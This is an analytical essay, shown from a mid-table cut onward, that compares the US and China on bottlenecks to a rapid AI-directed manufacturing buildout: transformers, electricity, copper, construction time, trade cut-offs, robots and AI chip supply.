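| Grid equipment | 54% | 8% | 17% |
| Electricity generation | 15% | 27% | 10% |
| Construction time | 14% | 29% | – |
| Machine tools | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Skilled factory trades | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Electricians and pipefitters | 5% | 10% | – |
| Copper | 0% | 0% | 39% |

The first limit in the United States depends mostly on who gets the transformers. If factories have to wait behind data centres and utilities, the first limit is probably transformers. If factories get an equal share, it is about equally likely to be construction time or electricity.

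The lowest ratio in this calculation averages about 0.35 for the United States, which would allow output to rise by 9%, and 0.67 for China, which would allow a rise of 17%. Both averages are below the lowest midpoints because any of several inputs could turn out worse than expected. The averages are probably too pessimistic, since the ratios tend to move together. For example, a slump in data centre construction would free transformers, power and electricians at once.

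The Chinese figure looks especially low. China's industrial output has been growing by almost 6% a year, which adds up to 19% in three years without any special effort. The reference case's 7.7% a year is only slightly faster, but it would be a huge change for American industry, whose electricity use rose by less than 1% in 2025.

Other evidence supports the gap between the countries. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 GW of data centres, more than twice the American figure. The estimate allows for the queues for turbines and transformers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that an American data centre takes about three years to build and that China is much faster (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that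 American data centre projects move faster than those in most other countries, so China may be the exception.

### How the order changes

The next table gives the first and second limits when one condition changes at a time. The entries are judgements based on the ratios, and those for the ten-year and robot cases are the most speculative.

| Case | US, first | US, second | China, first | China, second |
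|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | Grid equipment | Construction time | Copper | Skilled factory trades |
| One year | Construction time | Skilled factory trades | Construction time | Skilled factory trades |
| Ten years at the same yearly pace | Electricity | Undetermined | Copper | Electricity |
| Trade cut off between the blocs | Rare earths and similar minerals, for some products | Grid equipment | Iron ore | Copper |
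| Emergency powers | Construction time | Machine tools | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Robots replace most trades | Grid equipment or electricity | The other of the two | Copper | Grid equipment |

### One year or ten

With only one year to raise output by 25%, neither country could bring a new factory to full output in time. Epoch AI assumes that an American data centre needs about 150 days after its roof is on before it can operate. More transformers would not raise output, because there would be no finished new factories to connect.

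Nearly all the growth would have to come from existing plants. The earlier estimates of growth from those plants were 6–12% in the United States and 5–10% in China, and a single year would probably yield less. Extra shifts would need trained workers, so skilled trades would be the second limit. China would have almost no advantage, since its faster construction only starts to matter after about 18 months.

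A 25% rise over ten years would be easy, so a more useful comparison is ten years of growth at the same yearly pace, which would more than double output. Ten years is long enough to open transformer factories, expand toolmakers and train electricians. Construction time would delay only the last few factories.

Electricity would be harder. American industry would need about 115 TWh more each year, roughly as much as total US generation grew in 2025, and other users would also need more. Developers would have to add 20–90% more supply each year than in the three-year estimates. Goujon and colleagues expect little room to go beyond existing plans before 2030, but think advanced nuclear, geothermal power and long-duration storage could help a lot in the 2030s.

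China would need about 720 TWh more electricity each year for industry. If it kept adding power plants at 2025's record rate, it would come close to meeting both that need and other users' growth. Copper is the bigger problem, because by the tenth year China would need another 11–18 million tonnes annually, or 36–61% of what the world refines today. New mines and replacing copper with aluminium could cover much of that, but the IEA already expects a large copper shortfall by 2035 even without a buildout. The United States would need only 1–2.4 million tonnes more, which it could probably buy.

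### Trade cut off between the blocs

The effects of a trade cut-off depend on which countries are in each bloc. Goujon and colleagues group the United States with the rest of the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. If that group stopped trading with China, China would lose Australian iron ore, which makes up nearly half of its steelmakers' supply. It could still buy copper from Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

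The United States would lose Chinese rare earths, gallium and other minerals with small markets. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for a Prosperous America, reports that China also supplies 59% of American lithium-ion battery imports and makes 99% of the world's cathodes for the main type of grid battery. The coalition campaigns for protection from imports and may overstate these shares, but even much lower ones would be a problem for solar farms that need batteries to supply factories in the evening.

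Both countries would have ratios below zero for these materials on the main table's scale, because supply would fall below what existing factories use. China's loss would affect more products than the American one, since almost every factory needs steel, but ore stocks, scrap and more shipments from Brazil would reduce it. The American loss would affect turbines and chipmaking machines, among other products.

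The cut-off would also affect the AI systems running the buildout. Germanium goes into optical fibre, and Goujon and colleagues note that a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. They put China's share of germanium production at 79%. China would also lose out, because it would be cut off from most of the foreign memory chips it can still get.

### Emergency powers

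Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 partly so that presidents could move urgent orders to the front of manufacturers' queues. President Biden used another part of the act in 2022 to encourage transformer production, but that didn't take transformers away from other buyers.

If the government gave the buildout priority, its factories would need 23–38% of American transformer deliveries, and the transformer supply ratio would rise well above 1. Other buyers would receive 38–86% of the transformers they wanted. Holding other users' electricity demand at today's level would raise the electricity ratio to 1.2–1.6, and delaying construction of homes and offices would free electricians for the buildout.

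These powers would shorten construction time much less, and it would become the first limit at about 0.6. Output could then rise by about 15% instead of 12%. If officials also cut the time for permits and design to three months, the construction ratio would rise to 0.8–0.9. Machine tools would then be the first limit, at about 0.7, and many of them come from foreign companies that an American president can't command.

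Many of the diverted transformers would otherwise go to new data centres, so the government might slow the growth of the AI that plans the buildout. The diversion could still be worthwhile, because existing AI computing clusters would keep running, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

Deciding which users should go without is harder than moving their equipment. A reader commenting on Davidson and MacAskill's podcast distinguishes two uses of prices. One is to work out how to use resources, which a very capable AI could probably do well. The other is to find out what people want and how much they would pay for it, which the AI might find much harder. A planner would make a serious mistake if it took transformers from hospitals or water companies because they hadn't bid high enough.

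In China, the copper shortage at the midpoint is only about 0.3 million tonnes a year, or 2% of current use. The government could probably cover that by restricting copper in new housing. The remaining limits would then be so close to 1 that none would clearly come first.

### Robots in place of trades

If robots did most of the work of electricians, welders and machinists, the first limit might not change, because it isn't skilled labour in either country. Robots could also shorten American construction by working around the clock. If they cut building and installation to 12 months, the construction ratio would rise to at least 0.75, and grid equipment and electricity would then have the two lowest ratios.

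Robots that could also run existing factories at night would make a larger difference. The country could get most of its 25% from plants it already has, so it would need fewer transformers, machine tools and new buildings. Electricity would then be the most likely first limit, although night shifts use power when demand is low.

American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people, so 25% more work is equivalent to about 3 million jobs, or about 800,000 robots at Binder's rate of one robot for four workers. The world's current output of reducers would support only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went into humanoids.

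China is better placed than the United States to make robots. Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* cites a Reuters finding that Chinese authorities had directed more than $20 billion towards humanoid robots and related technology. A national plan in January 2026 called for pilot factories and training grounds, and one Beijing site reported using over 120 robots in more than 30 real settings. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* finds that other countries increasingly rely on Chinese robots. An American buildout that depended on them would struggle if trade stopped.

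### China's supply of AI chips

An AI-directed buildout also needs computer chips to run the AI, and China makes far fewer advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with computing power equal to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

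The gap is somewhat smaller in national totals. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, estimates that the American-led system makes about 20 times as much computing power as China. By 2028 it might make eight times as many chips as China, which might meet a third of its own demand. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

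Whether this would limit the buildout depends on what the AI has to do. In Binder's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips does the cognitive work of about 130 people. If those chips are similar to H100s, the chips Huawei produces in 2026 could do the work of about 14 million people. A tenth of that would equal the work of 1.4 million full-time planners and engineers, probably enough to design factories, program machines and schedule deliveries for the reference case.

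Huawei's yearly chip output wouldn't be enough to give every Chinese manufacturing worker a personal guide. At Binder's central estimate of the computing needed, it would do the work of 14 million people. Chinese manufacturing employs more than 100 million, so that would cover about one worker in seven. Binder's highest estimate is about 100 times the central one, and at that level Huawei's output would do the work of only 140,000 people. China also has older and imported chips, but other users want them too.

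Electricity wouldn't be much of a problem for Chinese AI. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, which would reduce China's 280 GW to the equivalent of about 110 GW. That would still be enough to match American computing capacity in 2030 if China could make the chips. They also rate Chinese AI models about equal overall to those of the G7 group, because China's cheap open models make up for its weaker position at the frontier. A factory planner may get more use from a good model that runs on few chips than from the most capable model.

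### What allied factories add

The United States has a much smaller industrial base than China. SCSP's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) puts China at nearly 35% of the world's gross manufacturing output and the United States at around 12%. The United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea together account for about a quarter.

Allies would help most with machine tools. If American factories worked 10% longer hours, the United States would need about €10 billion more in machine tools in the first year, or 23% of what all other countries outside China produce. Without the longer hours, it would need almost €17 billion, or 39%. Japanese and German toolmakers couldn't supply that without cutting off many existing customers, so allied capacity would raise the American ratio but might not bring it to 1.

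Japanese and South Korean companies are also preparing to make more grid equipment and generators, according to Goujon and colleagues. This could help with transformers, probably towards the end of the three years. Allies can do little about American permits or construction times.

The buildout could instead happen in the allied countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) predicts that American AI systems will tell workers in places such as Germany how to use their existing factories to make robots and other new products. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the manufacturing would be too. Factories in Germany wouldn't need American transformers. But the new machines would belong to German companies, or at least be in Germany, which matters if the aim is to make the United States itself an industrial power.

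### Views on who is better placed

Some analysts expect China's manufacturing scale to decide the outcome. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* argues that robot makers improve their products by building them repeatedly and fixing small mistakes, which is much easier with cheap factories nearby. In AI Proem's *What the U.S. Misreads About China’s Tech Rise with Kyle Chan*, Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, says China's strength lies in industries that support one another, such as batteries, electric cars, robots and AI.

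Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that AI progress that depends on building more chip factories and power plants would favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia. It also says that authoritarian governments might be able to save more of their national income. Binder's results suggest that extra saving would help only up to a point, because reinvesting more than half of output barely speeds up the first doubling.

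Others expect the country with the best AI to overcome its shortages. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots do the work, and that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' within a decade. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large head start and faced no attack or very strong trade embargo. It could sell valuable new products and buy materials and labour with the money.

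Forethought's version of the argument starts from growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one country starts at 10% growth a year and another, half its size, at 5%. After five years the first is three times as large as the second. But countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, but that other countries would probably copy its technology unless the United States made a large, coordinated effort to stop them. Forethought considers these conclusions tentative.

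The formula describes an economy that can turn output into more labour, which an AI-directed buildout with human workers can't do. In the first few years, an American company with plenty of money could buy copper and move up the queue for transformers and machine tools, but it couldn't buy a factory that nobody has built yet. The argument is therefore stronger for the stage after robots arrive than for the reference case.

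Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the race to expand industry. They also discuss how an economy twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance.

The supply ratios make the first possibility fairly plausible. If American manufacturing grew by 9–12% in three years and Chinese manufacturing by 17–22%, China would add more than five times as much output, because its manufacturing sector starts nearly three times as large. China would lose little of this growth by adopting AI a year late, since its industry already grows almost as fast as the reference case requires. Finding buyers is a more serious problem. Goujon and colleagues argue that China's strategy depends on foreign markets, and that trade restrictions could leave it with factories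 nobody needs. A government could use some of the extra output to build more factories at home, but not every product can be used that way.

The American lead in AI would matter much more if it produced capable robots years earlier, or if AI-directed factories in allied countries counted as part of the American side. It would matter less if Chinese companies could use models only a few months behind the best ones.

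### What an AI planner would do first

An AI planner in the United States should begin with transformers and permits, because a delay in either could make a factory miss the deadline. It would order standard transformers before it had chosen all the sites, then send them to the sites that could open soonest instead of dividing them among all the projects. It would also apply for permits for many sites at once and prefer land beside existing plants with spare grid connections.

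At the same time, the planner would add shifts at existing factories and choose new factories that use little power. If the new factories needed a third less power than the industrial average, the grid-equipment ratio would rise from about 0.5 to 0.75, and construction time would become the first limit. The planner would need to order machines from Japanese, German and South Korean toolmakers early enough for the machines to arrive as the buildings were finished, and promise to keep buying so that the toolmakers would expand.

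A Chinese planner would start with copper. It could change standards so that more power cables use aluminium, sign long-term contracts with mines, and stockpile copper before prices rose. It could also stockpile iron ore and controllers for machine tools in case trade stopped. Of the new factories, it should build machine-tool plants first, so that they can equip the others before the deadline.

An AI-directed buildout would have to use AI chips more carefully. Using them to program machines and coordinate suppliers can help thousands of workers at once, so those jobs should come before giving each worker a personal guide. The guides could go to new welders and machine operators, who would probably gain the most from them.
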